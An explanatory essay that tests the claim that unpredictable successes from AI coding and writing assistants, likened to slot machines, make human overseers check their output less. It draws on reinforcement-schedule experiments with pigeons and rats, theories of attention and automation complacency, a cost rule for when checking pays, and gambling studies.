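# Does Intermittent Success from AI Assistants Make Human Overseers Less Vigilant?

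## The claim and the terms needed to test it

An AI assistant produces code or text when a person asks for it. An agent is an assistant that also takes actions, such as editing files or running commands, often for many minutes without further instructions. Software developers and professional writers use both. Because both make mistakes, organisations usually make someone responsible for noticing and correcting them, such as a developer who reviews the code or a writer who checks the draft. That person is the overseer, and the arrangement is called human-in-the-loop oversight. It protects against mistakes only if the overseer keeps checking after a long run of mostly good results.

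Suppose a developer at a chain of gyms gives an agent twenty tasks in a week. Seventeen results are correct. One program crashes on launch and another fails the project's automated tests, so the developer sends both back. The last is a function that calculates each member's balance from approved charges, refunds and cancelled charges. It passes every test, but it treats refunds like cancellations and leaves them out of the sum, so it overstates what some members owe. The defect comes from a programming exercise that Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) designed for *Looks Fine to Me*, a study of how people supervise coding agents. Entering a 40-dollar charge and a 40-dollar refund would immediately reveal it, because the function returns 40 instead of zero. Rerunning the example that came with the task might well miss it, and a test with a cancelled charge would miss it because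 the code handles cancellations correctly.

The developer has now had eighteen apparent successes in twenty tries, with no warning of which tries would fail. Many users compare this experience to playing a slot machine.

### The slot-machine claim

Rachel Thomas's essay *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (January 2026) is one of the fuller statements of the comparison with gambling. It discusses the practice of using AI to generate large amounts of complex code, often with no intention that a person will read it. Thomas, who works at an AI company and uses AI every day, quotes the developer Armin Ronacher on his first months with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He did not sleep, prompted to excess for two months, and built tools that he "felt really great about" and then hardly used. Ronacher's post, *Agent Psychosis*, adds that the "dopamine hit" is real and that a person can build entire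 projects this way without any outside check. Thomas likens vibe coding to gambling, with its losses disguised as wins and its absorbed state of "dark flow". She says vibe coding gives people little clear feedback on how well they are doing and makes them feel more in control than they are, and they may learn only weeks or months later whether the code is any good.

Other writers put the claim more bluntly. In *Just one more prompt*, the newsletter writer bensadik repeats a Reddit description of results that are sometimes perfect and sometimes broken, "so you prompt again". LeadDev's *The "just one more prompt" era is here* (2026) describes a "slot machine" effect that keeps developers prompting late into the night.

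Thomas does not name a mechanism from the psychology of learning, but the standard explanation of why slot machines hold their players does have a name, the variable-ratio schedule. With that filled in, and with the worry about oversight made explicit, the claim rests on three premises:

1. An assistant's hits and misses resemble a variable-ratio schedule, in which reward follows an unpredictable number of attempts.
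2. Such a schedule makes people keep using the assistant, and leads them to trust it more than its record justifies.
3. People who keep using an assistant, and trust it too much, check its work less.

The last of these does not follow from the other two, because it concerns checking rather than continued use. Continued use means prompting or delegating to an assistant again, and checking means any act that could reveal an error, such as reading the code, running a test or looking up a citation. For example, an editor can commission a column from the same writer every week for ten years and still have every column fact-checked.

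Anthropic collected tips from its own staff on using Claude Code, its coding agent, and one of them, "Treat it like a slot machine", shows the two behaviours side by side. The developer saves the current state of the project, lets the agent work for thirty minutes, and then either accepts the result or throws it away and starts again. Repeated play is built into this method, and the developer decides how thoroughly to judge the result of each round.

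The comparison with gambling is weakest here, because a slot machine displays the outcome of every play and leaves the player nothing to check, while an agent's user often has to find out the outcome. The user in the Reddit description does look each time, if only to see whether the program runs, and someone hooked on seeing things work might look more often than a bored colleague. But Dissanayake and colleagues point out that a user may also keep prompting, reviewing and approving while paying only superficial attention to the details that need human judgement.

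Research on reinforcement schedules also cannot settle the matter alone. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a paper on how AI models respond to rare events, does not use gambling as its framework because the schedule literature deals with subjects working to obtain a reward, which differs from reacting to a rare event. An overseer who has to catch one wrong function among eighteen plausible ones is reacting to a rare event, and whatever keeps the same person prompting may have little bearing on that task.

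### Rewards and schedules

Reinforcement is the process by which a pleasant consequence makes the behaviour that preceded it more likely, as the textbook chapter *Operant Conditioning* explains. For example, a developer who asks an AI assistant for a function and gets one that works becomes slightly more likely to ask again. A schedule of reinforcement is the rule that determines which responses earn a reward. Continuous reinforcement rewards every response, while partial reinforcement rewards only some. Macmillan's *Schedules of Reinforcement* divides partial schedules into ratio schedules, where rewards depend on the number of responses, and interval schedules, where they depend on the time elapsed.

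A fixed-ratio schedule gives a reward after a set number of responses. A writing assistant would follow this schedule if it delivered a usable paragraph at every third request. Arnould's thesaurus entry *variable ratio schedule of reinforcement* defines a variable-ratio schedule as one where the number of responses fluctuates around an average. The usable paragraph might arrive at the first request, then at the sixth, then at the second, and at the third on average. On an interval schedule, extra responses do little to hasten the reward. A developer who checks the screen every minute while an agent does a half-hour job will not get the result any sooner.

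The random-ratio schedule has the simplest arithmetic. *A re-examination of responding on ratio and regulated-probability interval schedules* describes it as a fixed probability of reward, *q*, for every response. A reward then comes once every 1/*q* responses on average, and the chance that the first reward comes at response *n* is (1 − *q*)^(*n* − 1) × *q*. According to *Understanding the psychology of mobile gambling*, gambling operates on this type of schedule.

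The gym developer's eighteen apparent successes in twenty prompts give a *q* of 0.9, or about one reward every 1.1 prompts. If the outcomes were independent, a given pair of consecutive prompts would both fail 1 per cent of the time. A gambling machine that pays on one play in ten gives a win every ten plays on average, and a gambler has about a 35 per cent chance of winning nothing in ten plays. Neither the developer nor the gambler can predict the next outcome, but the developer's experience is much closer to continuous reinforcement.

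The developer's figure is eighteen, not seventeen, because the faulty billing function was as rewarding as correct code. Reinforcement depends on perceived success, so an undiscovered error encourages the next prompt as much as correct work would. Checking can turn what felt like a reward into a disappointment.

Much of the case for persistence rests on the partial reinforcement extinction effect. *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* describes it as a paradox: once rewards stop, behaviour rewarded only occasionally lasts longer than behaviour rewarded consistently. If an update left an assistant permanently unable to write working code, the effect implies that people used to an erratic assistant would keep prompting longer than people whose assistant had never failed.

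### Errors, trust and attention

Error prevalence is the share of reviewed outputs or actions that contain an error. For the developer who receives all twenty tasks, it is three in twenty, or 15 per cent. For a colleague who sees only the eighteen that passed the tests, it is one in eighteen, or a little under 6 per cent. The colleague has fewer errors to find, and the remaining one is harder to detect because it has no obvious signs.

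That error is a silent failure, which only checking can find. A visible failure shows up as a crash, a failed test or a draft that breaks off mid-sentence. In writing, a familiar silent failure is a neatly formatted reference to an article that does not exist. *AIRA* (2026), a framework for inspecting AI-generated code, lists several kinds in software, including code that catches an error and discards it, so that the program keeps running in a degraded state with no sign of the problem in its output.

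Tests can miss such failures even when no one has been careless. *TinyMonOS* (2026) describes an operating system, written by an AI agent, in which the code that stored data in an array and the code that read it back used the same wrong formula for the position, so the two errors cancelled. A test that stores data and reads it back can therefore show that the two pieces of code are consistent without showing that they are correct. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that agents that repair security flaws should not be judged only by whether their code compiles and passes the tests. Whether a failure is silent thus depends on the available tests as well as on the code. The billing error, for example, becomes visible once someone adds a test with a charge and an equal refund.

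Vigilance is sustained readiness to detect rare, unannounced events. Researchers measure it by how many events a person detects and how quickly. A developer reading their twentieth set of code changes that week needs vigilance to notice a missing subtraction.

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant, so that failures go unnoticed. For example, a journalist opens every source behind an assistant's first ten drafts, then opens none behind the eleventh, even though it accuses a named person of fraud. Skipping the sources for a list of picnic spots might be sensible, because the stakes are low. Automation bias means accepting an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. For instance, an assistant attributes a crash to the code that reads dates, and the developer rewrites that code without opening the error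 log.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the assistant is on the task. Suppose an assistant formats references correctly 98 times in 100 but summarises the cited articles correctly only 70 times in 100. A writer with calibrated trust expects roughly those rates and does not take tidy formatting as a sign of an accurate summary. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term appropriate reliance for the corresponding behaviour, which is intervening on erroneous outputs and relying on the system when it works well. Trust is an expectation, which is different from the act of checking. A lawyer may rightly expect 98 correct references in 100 and still look up every one before filing a brief.

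### What the overseer does

Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when action is needed to reduce risk. People can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise the need and have enough control to act on it. With an agent, they can do so either during the work or after it.

An overseer reviewing finished work compares the result with what the task required, reads some or all of it, and tries it on cases where it might break. The overseer then accepts the work, corrects it or sends it back. Anthropic's *best practices* for Claude Code recommend having the agent show evidence such as test output, because a claim of success alone gives the reviewer nothing to examine. Such evidence makes review faster, but in the gym example the test output would have shown all tests passing.

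Action approval is a narrower decision. The agent stops before a step, such as deleting a folder or installing a package, and the overseer allows or refuses that one step, usually based on a line or two of text. Approval can prevent damage that an overseer could only discover afterward in a review. It is poorly suited to finding the billing error, because every step that led to it (opening the file, editing the function, running the tests) was reasonable to allow. Overseers may also pay less attention as they handle more requests over a working day, a decline called approval fatigue.

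Many agents let users turn off some or all approvals. Anthropic says its engineers use an "auto-accept mode" for prototypes and peripheral features and review the result afterwards, but watch the agent in real time when it works on core business logic. A developer in auto-accept mode makes fewer approval decisions but may still review the finished code carefully.

### What would count for and against each premise

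Ordered records of prompts and their outcomes can test whether AI assistance resembles a variable-ratio schedule. They would support the resemblance if successes come irregularly, users cannot tell beforehand which requests will fail, and further attempts bring further successes at a fairly steady rate. The resemblance would be weaker if users can tell easy requests from hard ones, since the failures are then partly predictable. It would also be weaker if more careful prompts reliably raise the success rate, because skill does not improve the odds on a slot machine. A success rate close to 100 per cent would weaken the resemblance too, even if the remaining failures were irregular.

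Long hours of prompting are poor evidence that irregular reward makes people persist, because people also spend long hours with tools that are simply useful. A better test would give two groups assistants that succeed equally often on average, but at regular intervals for one group and irregular intervals for the other. Both assistants would then start failing every time, and the experimenter would count the prompts each person sends before giving up. The premise would gain support if the irregular group sent more prompts, and lose support if the groups sent equal numbers or if there were signs that people in both groups used the assistant only as much as its output was worth to them.

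Inflated trust has to be measured separately from continued use, since a gambler may keep playing a machine he believes is rigged. Researchers can ask users to predict the assistant's success rate and compare the answers with its record. Predictions above the true rate would show inflated trust. To attribute the inflation to irregular success, researchers would also have to find that predictions are higher when success is irregular than when it is regular at the same average rate. The opposite is quite possible, since a failure that nobody can explain may well make people trust a tool less.

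To test whether intermittent success reduces checking, an experiment would have to vary how predictable success is while holding error prevalence, the stakes and the effort of checking constant. It would also have to record continued use and checking separately for each person. It could use Dissanayake and colleagues' measures of how thorough people believed they were, what they observably did to evaluate the work, and whether they found and fixed the planted defect. The premise would be supported if people whose assistant succeeded unpredictably prompted more, trusted it more, ran fewer relevant tests and missed more silent failures. It would fail if they prompted more and inspected just as much, or if irregular visible failures made them look harder. Checking might also decline just as much with an assistant whose few errors came at regular intervals, in which case the decline would be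 due to how often the assistant succeeds rather than its unpredictability.

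## What learning theory predicts for using an assistant and for checking it

Much of what psychologists know about unpredictable reward goes back to experiments in which pigeons pecked a lit key for grain. Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner recorded about 70,000 hours of behaviour for their 1957 book *Schedules of Reinforcement*, and one of their comparisons bears directly on the slot-machine claim. They put a pigeon on a variable-ratio schedule, in which the number of pecks required for each reward varied from 1 to 720 and averaged 360. In a good session the bird sustained about seven pecks a second. When they then required exactly 360 pecks every time, the bird began to pause after each reward, and in the last 70 minutes of its third session it pecked only 250 times. The longer pauses disappeared once the requirement varied again. The average number of pecks required had stayed about the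 same, so the irregularity seems to have kept the bird working.

However, that happened at a requirement of 360 pecks. Under the fixed requirement, a pigeon that has just eaten must peck many times before it can eat again, while under the variable one the next peck may bring food. A developer whose assistant succeeds nine times in ten never faces such a long stretch without reward, whether the failures come regularly or not. Even with irregular rewards, the birds stopped pecking altogether when the average requirement grew too large, and Ferster and Skinner had to raise it in careful steps. An assistant that succeeded once in fifty requests would presumably lose most of its users, even if its successes came irregularly.

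Irregularity doesn't explain why variable-ratio birds peck so fast, either. Ferster and Skinner tested this by wiring two pigeons' boxes together. The first pigeon earned grain after an unpredictable number of pecks. Each time it did, the second pigeon could also get grain with its next peck, however many times it had pecked before. Rewards came equally often and equally unpredictably for both birds, yet by the fourth session the first was pecking two to three times a second and the second slightly less than once. Ferster and Skinner attributed the difference to the ratio schedule, which favours fast pecking because more pecks bring more grain. A second pair did not repeat the result. Its first bird slowed so much on the ratio schedule that it left a requirement of 1,980 pecks unfinished for four hours, and after retraining it pecked about as fast as its partner. If the ratio explanation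 holds for assistants, people prompt quickly because each prompt is another chance of a working result, and they would do so even if the assistant's successes were perfectly regular.

The birds trained on a variable-ratio schedule did not keep pecking especially long once the grain stopped. Extinction is the decline of a response that no longer brings reward. Four of Ferster and Skinner's records show these birds slowing to a very low rate, or taking long pauses, after roughly 3,000 to 8,000 pecks. A bird trained on a variable-interval schedule, where reward depends on elapsed time, made 18,000 pecks while it gradually slowed. These are single birds with different histories, and none had earned grain with every peck, so the comparison cannot measure the partial reinforcement extinction effect. But it counts against the idea that variable-ratio training makes a response uniquely persistent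 after rewards stop.

### Why partial reward can outlast steady reward

Animals that found food on only half their trials keep responding longer after the food stops than animals that found it on every trial. This extinction effect is well documented, but many theories of learning do not easily explain it. Seitz, Stolyarova and Blaisdell explain why in *Inhibitory Stimulus–Response Associations Influence the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect*. Those theories assume that a response becomes more likely as the learned link between situation and response grows stronger. If rewards strengthen that link, the animals rewarded half the time should have a weaker link and give up sooner.

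One answer is that the animal has trouble noticing that rewards have stopped. The textbook chapter *Resistance to Extinction* credits this idea to Mowrer and Jones, who thought that extinction consists of learning to tell the present situation, without rewards, from the earlier one. The first empty dish is new to a rat that has always found food, but not to a rat that has found food only half the time. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* gives the modern version, in which partial reward makes training and extinction harder to tell apart. It cites a simulated learner that relied on the time since its last reward and showed the same effect.

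*Reconceptualized Associative Learning* treats extinction as an example of a more general problem. Dividing successes by attempts to estimate a success rate assumes that the rate stayed constant over those attempts. Users of an assistant face the same problem, because an update can change the assistant's success rate without notice.

Suppose an update cuts the rate to 40 per cent, and the user wants evidence of 20 to 1 that this has happened. Each outcome multiplies the odds by its probability under the new rate divided by its probability under the old one. If the old rate was 70 per cent, a failure doubles the odds (0.6 ÷ 0.3), and a success multiplies them by 0.57 (0.4 ÷ 0.7). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the average gain per trial is:

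0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.7) + 0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.3) = −0.224 + 0.416 = 0.192

The target is ln 20, or about 3.00. Dividing 3.00 by 0.192 gives about 16 trials on average. If the old rate was 99 per cent, the gain is much larger:

0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.99) + 0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.01) = −0.363 + 2.457 = 2.094

That gives 1.4 trials. In practice the user is waiting for a failure, because a single one provides 60-to-1 evidence. The first failure comes on the first or second trial 84 per cent of the time. For the gym developer, whose assistant appeared to succeed 90 per cent of the time, it takes about four trials.

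A total breakdown is closer to extinction in the laboratory. For a user accustomed to 90 per cent success, the evidence of a breakdown passes 20 to 1 after two straight failures, and for one accustomed to 70 per cent, after three. A gambler whose machine used to pay on one play in ten needs 29 losing plays. So if people persist because they have not noticed a change, a mostly successful assistant should produce very little persistence. Irregular timing of failures adds almost no persistence. Two failures in a row prove that something has changed if the assistant has always failed on exactly every third request, while a user whose assistant has failed on a third of requests at random needs three to pass 20 to 1.

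This arithmetic makes the change easier to notice by assuming that the user knows both rates and sees every failure. If the update makes the assistant fail silently, those failures look like successes, and the evidence favours the old rate. Even a developer who notices the change might reasonably keep using an assistant that works 40 per cent of the time, if a failed attempt takes only a minute.

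### Memory and frustration

The calculation also ignores the order of failures, so three scattered failures count as much as three in a row. Capaldi (1994), in *The sequential view*, reviews decades of experiments in which hungry rats ran down an alley to a box that sometimes held food, and argues that the order of rewards matters as well as their number. In one example, some rats received a repeating cycle of a small reward, no reward and a large reward, while others received the large reward first and the small one last. Both groups received the same total, but the rats whose empty trial came just before the large reward kept running for longer after the rewards stopped.

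Capaldi's explanation is that a rat remembers how its last few runs ended. If it runs while remembering an empty box and then finds food, that memory becomes a signal to run. The number of empty trials in a row before a reward, which he calls N-length, is therefore very important. Extinction is a long series of empty trials, so a rat that has often found food after three of them is better prepared for it than a rat that has never had more than one before a reward. Experimenters could undo this preparation by placing the rat in a baited box between an empty run and the next rewarded one. The memory of food then replaced the memory of the empty box, and the rats gave up quickly during extinction. This didn't work when the baited box differed in brightness from the one at the end of the alley, which fits Capaldi's explanation if the change of surroundings kept the newer memory from replacing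 the older one.

Capaldi's review also bears on the best test of the second premise, which is to compare regular and irregular success at the same average rate. In 1953, Tyler, Wortz and Bitterman found that rats fed on an irregular half of their runs persisted longer than rats fed on every other run. This favours the slot-machine claim, but in later experiments the regular schedule produced more persistence after brief training. Capaldi's account explains both results. Rats on the regular schedule get repeated practice at learning that food follows a single empty box. Rats on the irregular schedule divide their practice between one, two and three empty boxes in a row, so they need long training to learn all of these well.

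More recent rat experiments also support an explanation based on memory rather than a simple estimate of the success rate. *The Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect Depends on Learning About Nonreinforced Trials* (2019) concludes that the effect comes from what the animal learned on unrewarded trials, not from a difference in the chance of reward per trial. An assistant user's persistence would then depend on how many failures in a row have ended in success. Someone who once got a working program on the seventh attempt has learned to expect that another attempt might work after repeated failures. The gym developer, with two visible failures in twenty tasks, has had little chance to learn this.

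Abram Amsel based his explanation on emotion instead. *Precis of Frustration Theory* (Amsel, 1994) describes four stages. Early rewards teach the animal to expect food. Once it expects food, an empty box causes frustration, and the animal soon begins to anticipate that frustration on the way to the box. The anticipation interferes with running, so the animal hesitates and its speed varies. If it keeps running anyway, it sometimes finds food while in this state, and anticipated frustration gradually becomes a cue to continue. In extinction the animal feels frustrated on every run, but unlike an animal that has always found food, it has already learned to run when frustrated.

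Rat pups show the effect at 14 days of age but not at 11, so it probably does not require deliberately estimating the odds. Amsel also thinks that an animal that has learned to persist through one kind of disruption becomes harder to discourage by other kinds. A developer who has spent years getting unreliable software to work might therefore already be persistent when they first use an assistant.

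His theory also allows for the opposite outcome. Some animals stay stuck in the conflict of the third stage, and others learn to avoid the goal, in which case partial reward makes them give up sooner. This makes the theory hard to apply to a new case, because it can explain both a developer who keeps prompting late into the night and one who uninstalls the tool after a week. It does suggest that the difference may depend on whether people's early frustrations with an assistant ended in success.

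### Finding an error as the reward for checking

All of this concerns continued use of the assistant. Checking its output is a separate response that needs its own reward, and the obvious candidate is finding an error.

In experiments published in 1957 and 1958, the psychologist James Holland tested whether detecting a signal rewards people for looking at a display. *A vigilance-like decrement without vigilance* (Riddick, 1969) describes his method. Participants sat in the dark and had to report movements of a pointer. They could see it only by pressing a key that produced a brief flash of light, so each press recorded a look. Holland scheduled the pointer's movements as other experimenters schedule food for animals. The participants' records of looking resembled the animals' records of responding for food on the same schedules, suggesting that detecting a signal rewarded looking much as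 food rewards pecking.

Vigilance studies typically find that people detect fewer signals as a watch goes on. Riddick points out that only one of Holland's experiments showed such a decline. That experiment used brief signals, whereas in the others the pointer stayed displaced until the participant reset it. Riddick therefore gave two pigeons a similar task with food. Grain became available at irregular times, at least 45 seconds after the last reward, and a pigeon could collect it only by pecking within one second. Over two-hour sessions, the pigeons collected a falling share of the available grain. One bird's pecking slowed, while the other kept pecking at about the same rate but apparently timed its pecks less well. The experiment shows that rare, brief rewards for sampling can produce something like a loss of vigilance, although results from two pigeons can't establish why people miss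 signals.

If Holland was right, an assistant puts its overseer on two reinforcement schedules at once, one for prompting and one for checking. Suppose that 2 per cent of outputs contain an error and that checking catches half of those errors. Prompting then appears to succeed almost every time, while checking finds an error once in 100 checks on average. If 20 per cent of outputs contained errors, checking would find one about once in ten checks. Ferster and Skinner's birds stopped responding when a ratio grew too large, so an improving assistant could gradually extinguish checking while it strengthened the habit of prompting. Checking would fade because errors were rare. Their irregular timing might even help sustain it, since irregular reward kept the pigeon on 360 pecks working when regular reward did not.

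Prompting could also displace checking. A ratio schedule favours speed, and every minute spent reading code delays the next prompt. A person who wants working results might therefore skip the reading without trusting the assistant any more than before. Again, an assistant that failed at perfectly regular intervals would create the same pressure.

Holland's participants had no reason to dislike finding a signal, because their task was to report it. A developer who finds a bug may feel clever but also has more work to do, so for some people the pleasant outcome of a check is finding nothing. That would reward checks that are likely to pass, such as rerunning the example that came with the billing task, and discourage the charge-and-refund test that would expose the error. Developers could then keep running the same number of checks while those checks became less useful.

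### Two theories of attention

Learning theorists have also asked what makes an animal or a person attend to a cue, and their two main answers conflict. In the theory of John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall, attention follows surprise. *The ecology of human fear* gives the rule, which in simplified notation is:

αₙ = |λ − V|ₙ₋₁

α is the attention a cue receives on trial *n*, λ is the outcome of the previous trial, and V is the outcome the learner expected. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the error matters, so an unexpectedly good result attracts as much attention as an unexpectedly bad one.

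Suppose a working result counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and long experience has taught the user to expect the assistant's average success rate, *s*. The error is then 1 − *s* after a success and *s* after a failure, so it averages 2*s*(1 − *s*). Under the Pearce–Hall rule, attention follows the size of this error, averaging 0.04 for an assistant that succeeds 98 per cent of the time and 0.42, more than ten times as much, for one that succeeds 70 per cent of the time. If the 70 per cent assistant failed only on tasks its user had learned to recognise, such as anything involving dates, the user would expect each result correctly and average attention would fall to zero. The rule thus predicts more attention to an unpredictable assistant than to a predictable one, which is the reverse of the slot-machine claim's third premise.

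However, a silent failure causes no surprise. When the billing function passed its tests, the gym developer's prediction error was as small as it would have been for correct code. In this simple form, the rule also uses only the previous trial, so attention jumps after a visible failure and falls again after the next success.

Nicholas Mackintosh proposed that attention goes to the cues that predict best. In his rule, as *The Role of Prediction in Learned Predictiveness* sets it out, attention to cue A rises if A alone leaves a smaller prediction error than all the other cues present taken together:

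|λ − V_A| < |λ − V_r|

V_A is the outcome that A predicts, and V_r is the outcome that the remaining cues predict. If A predicts the outcome no better than the remaining cues, attention to A falls. A developer deciding whether a change works can go by the test results, the agent's summary or the code itself. If the tests have usually been right and are easier to interpret than the code, the developer's attention should increasingly shift from the code to the tests. That is efficient until the tests miss something. An assistant with an excellent record could likewise become a strong cue that the work will be fine, and an overseer who attends closely to that cue is not examining the work itself.

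*The Dopamine Prediction Error*, a review of research on reward learning, reports strong evidence for both theories in humans and other animals. *Uncertainty and Predictiveness Modulate Attention in Human Predictive Learning* suggests that the theories may describe separate processes and points to hybrid models that combine them. An experiment in *Signed and unsigned reward prediction errors dynamically enhance learning and memory* found signs of both in the same people. Large surprises in either direction made participants learn faster, as Pearce and Hall's theory predicts. But participants also revised their estimates less after an unexpected outcome if they already valued the cue highly. A failure by an assistant with a good reputation might therefore draw attention without doing much damage to that reputation.

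The theories also differ on how quickly a user should learn something new about a familiar assistant. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* notes, in discussing behavioural teaching, that a cue with a highly reliable history should support faster learning of a new distinction under Mackintosh's theory and slower learning under Pearce and Hall's. An experiment could test this with assistants by giving one group a very reliable assistant and another an erratic one, then making both assistants fail only on currency calculations and recording which group notices first.

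Attention in these theories mostly means how readily someone learns about a cue, which differs from opening a file to check an assistant's work. Still, simple learning mechanisms may explain more than the laboratory tasks suggest. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer model, built from networks of simple connected units, that reproduces the basic complacency effect. It also reproduces the effect of variable reliability, which improved monitoring in a 1993 experiment. The model shows that this kind of learning could produce these findings, though other mechanisms might also do so.

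### When a check is worth its cost

These theories concern what overseers are likely to do. Whether they ought to check is a question of cost. Let *p* be the chance that an output contains an error, *q* the chance that a check finds it (in the arithmetic of reward schedules, *q* meant the chance of reward), *L* the loss that finding it would prevent, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking pays when:

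*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and finds half of all errors, and an error that slips through takes 60 minutes to repair later. If 20 per cent of outputs contain an error, a check saves an average of 0.20 × 0.5 × 60 = 6 minutes of repair, slightly more than the time it takes. At 2 per cent it saves only 0.6 minutes, and the overseer should spend the time on something else. Checking saves time overall only when the error rate is above about 17 per cent.

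A larger loss from an error can easily make a check worthwhile. At the gym, one in eighteen of the results that passed the tests was wrong, so a check is not worthwhile if an error wastes 60 minutes. If wrong balances would instead leave the company with ten hours of refunds and apologies, the same check saves almost 17 minutes on average. A better check also helps, such as the charge-and-refund test, which takes perhaps a minute.

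With these costs, an overseer should check an unpredictable assistant more than a predictable one when errors are common, and less when errors are rare. If one output in five is wrong, an overseer who knows that it is always the fifth needs to check only that one, but an overseer facing random errors has to check them all. If one in fifty is wrong, a known pattern still justifies checking the fiftieth output, but random errors are too rare to justify checking any.

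Checking also shows whether *p* has changed, a benefit the rule leaves out. An overseer who calculates that checks are not worth the effort, and stops making them, will keep using the old value of *p* after an update has made it wrong. A few random checks would guard against this, even when each one is not worth the effort on its own.

The rule also affects how researchers should interpret missed errors. Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs are faulty. An overseer who follows the cost rule and checks none misses all 20, and one who checks every output with a 50 per cent chance of spotting each fault still misses about ten. Researchers cannot tell from either total whether the overseer monitored too little. The engineers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missed signals alone do not prove complacency in people monitoring automation, because even an operator who divides attention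 in the best possible way will miss some. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on aviation safety, quotes their objection to the word itself: "To claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator". To support a claim of complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have looked and show that they looked less often.

How much a person should monitor automation depends on which losses a researcher counts. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated the best monitoring strategy for a flight simulation in which automation handled one of several tasks. That strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas under the simple rule above it depends on *p*. The paper then applied its model to data from earlier experiments and found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored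 in a way that led to greater losses. This is better evidence of poor monitoring than a count of misses, if one accepts the model's choice of losses.

### How far a prompt resembles a peck

On a ratio schedule, a pigeon can earn more only by pecking more, because no way of pecking works better than another. A developer can improve the request by describing the task more precisely, breaking it into parts or supplying an example that the code must handle. A failure may also show what was wrong with the request, which makes the second attempt more likely to succeed. Prompting again is then more like revising a draft than playing a slot machine again. The slot-machine comparison fits best when someone resends the same request and hopes for a better result, and even then the sensible number of attempts depends on how much time or money each one takes.

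Ferster and Skinner's pigeons were also hungry, usually kept at about 80 per cent of their normal weight, and had little else to do in the box. A developer using an assistant can instead write the function by hand or stop working. Animal experiments cannot show how strongly irregular reward keeps people at a task when they have such alternatives, so that question needs experiments with human gamblers.

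Rewards from an assistant vary enormously in size, from a renamed variable to a working program that would have taken a week. Amsel reports that after continuous reward, animals give up faster once rewards stop if the rewards were large. After partial reward the effect reverses, and Capaldi describes several experiments in which large rewards following unrewarded trials produced more persistence than small ones. On this evidence, a person whose assistant fails repeatedly and then does a week's work in ten minutes would be harder to discourage than one who gets small, dependable help. This is probably the best argument from learning theory for the "one more prompt" story, and it depends on the size and order of successes as much as on their unpredictability.

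The two cases also differ in timing. A pigeon finds out whether grain is good when it eats it, but a developer may accept code that later turns out to be wrong. The gym developer could be several hundred prompts further on when a member disputes a bill, if anyone ever does. Even then, the complaint may go to the accounts department and never affect how the developer checks the next function.

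## Gambling research and reports of compulsive prompting

*Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* reports an experiment by University of Nottingham researchers in which 122 people played a simulated slot machine that paid out on either 30 or 70 per cent of plays. Unlike Ferster and Skinner's pigeons, the players could skip any play. A losing play cost 3p and a winning one brought in 20p on average. Once a player had won £10, the machine stopped paying without warning, and the researchers counted how many of the next 50 chances to gamble the player took.

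People used to the machine that paid less often kept playing far longer. With ten-second pauses between plays, they made about 26 losing plays out of 50, as estimated by one of the paper's statistical models, compared with about 6 for people used to the machine that paid more often. With three-second pauses, the estimates are 19 and 8. The reward rate accounted for 42 per cent of the variation in persistence that the experiment's other factors did not explain, which is a large effect.

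Some of that gap may have other causes. The researchers dropped three players who quit almost immediately after the wins stopped, all from the group with rare wins and long pauses, because they had treated £10 as a target. A bigger problem is that the persistent players had more than three times as much practice, since winning £10 takes roughly 250 plays at the lower win rate and 75 at the higher one.

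Both machines paid at random, so the experiment shows the effect of rarer wins but not of unpredictability. Most AI assistants resemble the machine with more frequent wins. Its players gambled more often while it was paying and gave up sooner once it stopped. The paper cites conflicting results on unpredictability. Some studies found more persistence under random rewards than under regular ones, mainly when rewards were very rare, but an animal study found no difference.

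The same experiment provides a small test of whether irregular reward distorts judgement. After playing the slot machine, participants judged how well a fictional drug worked for patients who recovered 80 per cent of the time whether or not they took it. Participants overestimated its effect, but those who had won rarely were no more mistaken than those who had won often, and everyone's judgements improved with practice.

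A single large win also seems not to make people persist longer. In 2001 Kassinove and Schare varied whether players of a simulated slot machine had a big win, and it made no difference to how long they kept playing after the wins stopped. This is some evidence against the idea that one large success from an assistant keeps a developer prompting through later failures, although a large reward made Capaldi's rats persist longer only when it followed unrewarded runs.

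### Near misses

In their 2001 experiment, Kassinove and Schare found that near misses affected how long people kept playing after the wins stopped. A near miss is a loss that looks almost like a win, such as two cherries and a lemon on a slot machine. Skinner had suggested in 1953 that near misses keep people playing at no cost to the machine's owner. In the experiment, groups with a 15, 30 or 45 per cent chance of a near miss averaged 5.9, 10.3 and 6.7 further plays, respectively.

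In *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019) doubt that this shows much. A few very persistent players could have raised the middle group's average, and the machine showed no near misses during the final phase, so it is unclear how near misses could have kept anyone playing. The paper also describes a flaw in another well-known experiment, by Côté and colleagues, in which a near miss preceded every win. A win came straight after nine of the 12 near misses, so players had good reason to try again after a near miss, which is never true on a real slot machine.

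Attempts to repeat the early results have mostly failed. Strickland and Grote found that more people chose to continue when winning symbols tended to appear on the first reels, but those who continued did not play for longer. Reid tried twice to reproduce this and got no significant effect either time. Ghezzi and colleagues found that the frequency of near misses mattered in one of three experiments. Records from 36 people playing electronic roulette in a casino showed no sign that near misses prolonged play.

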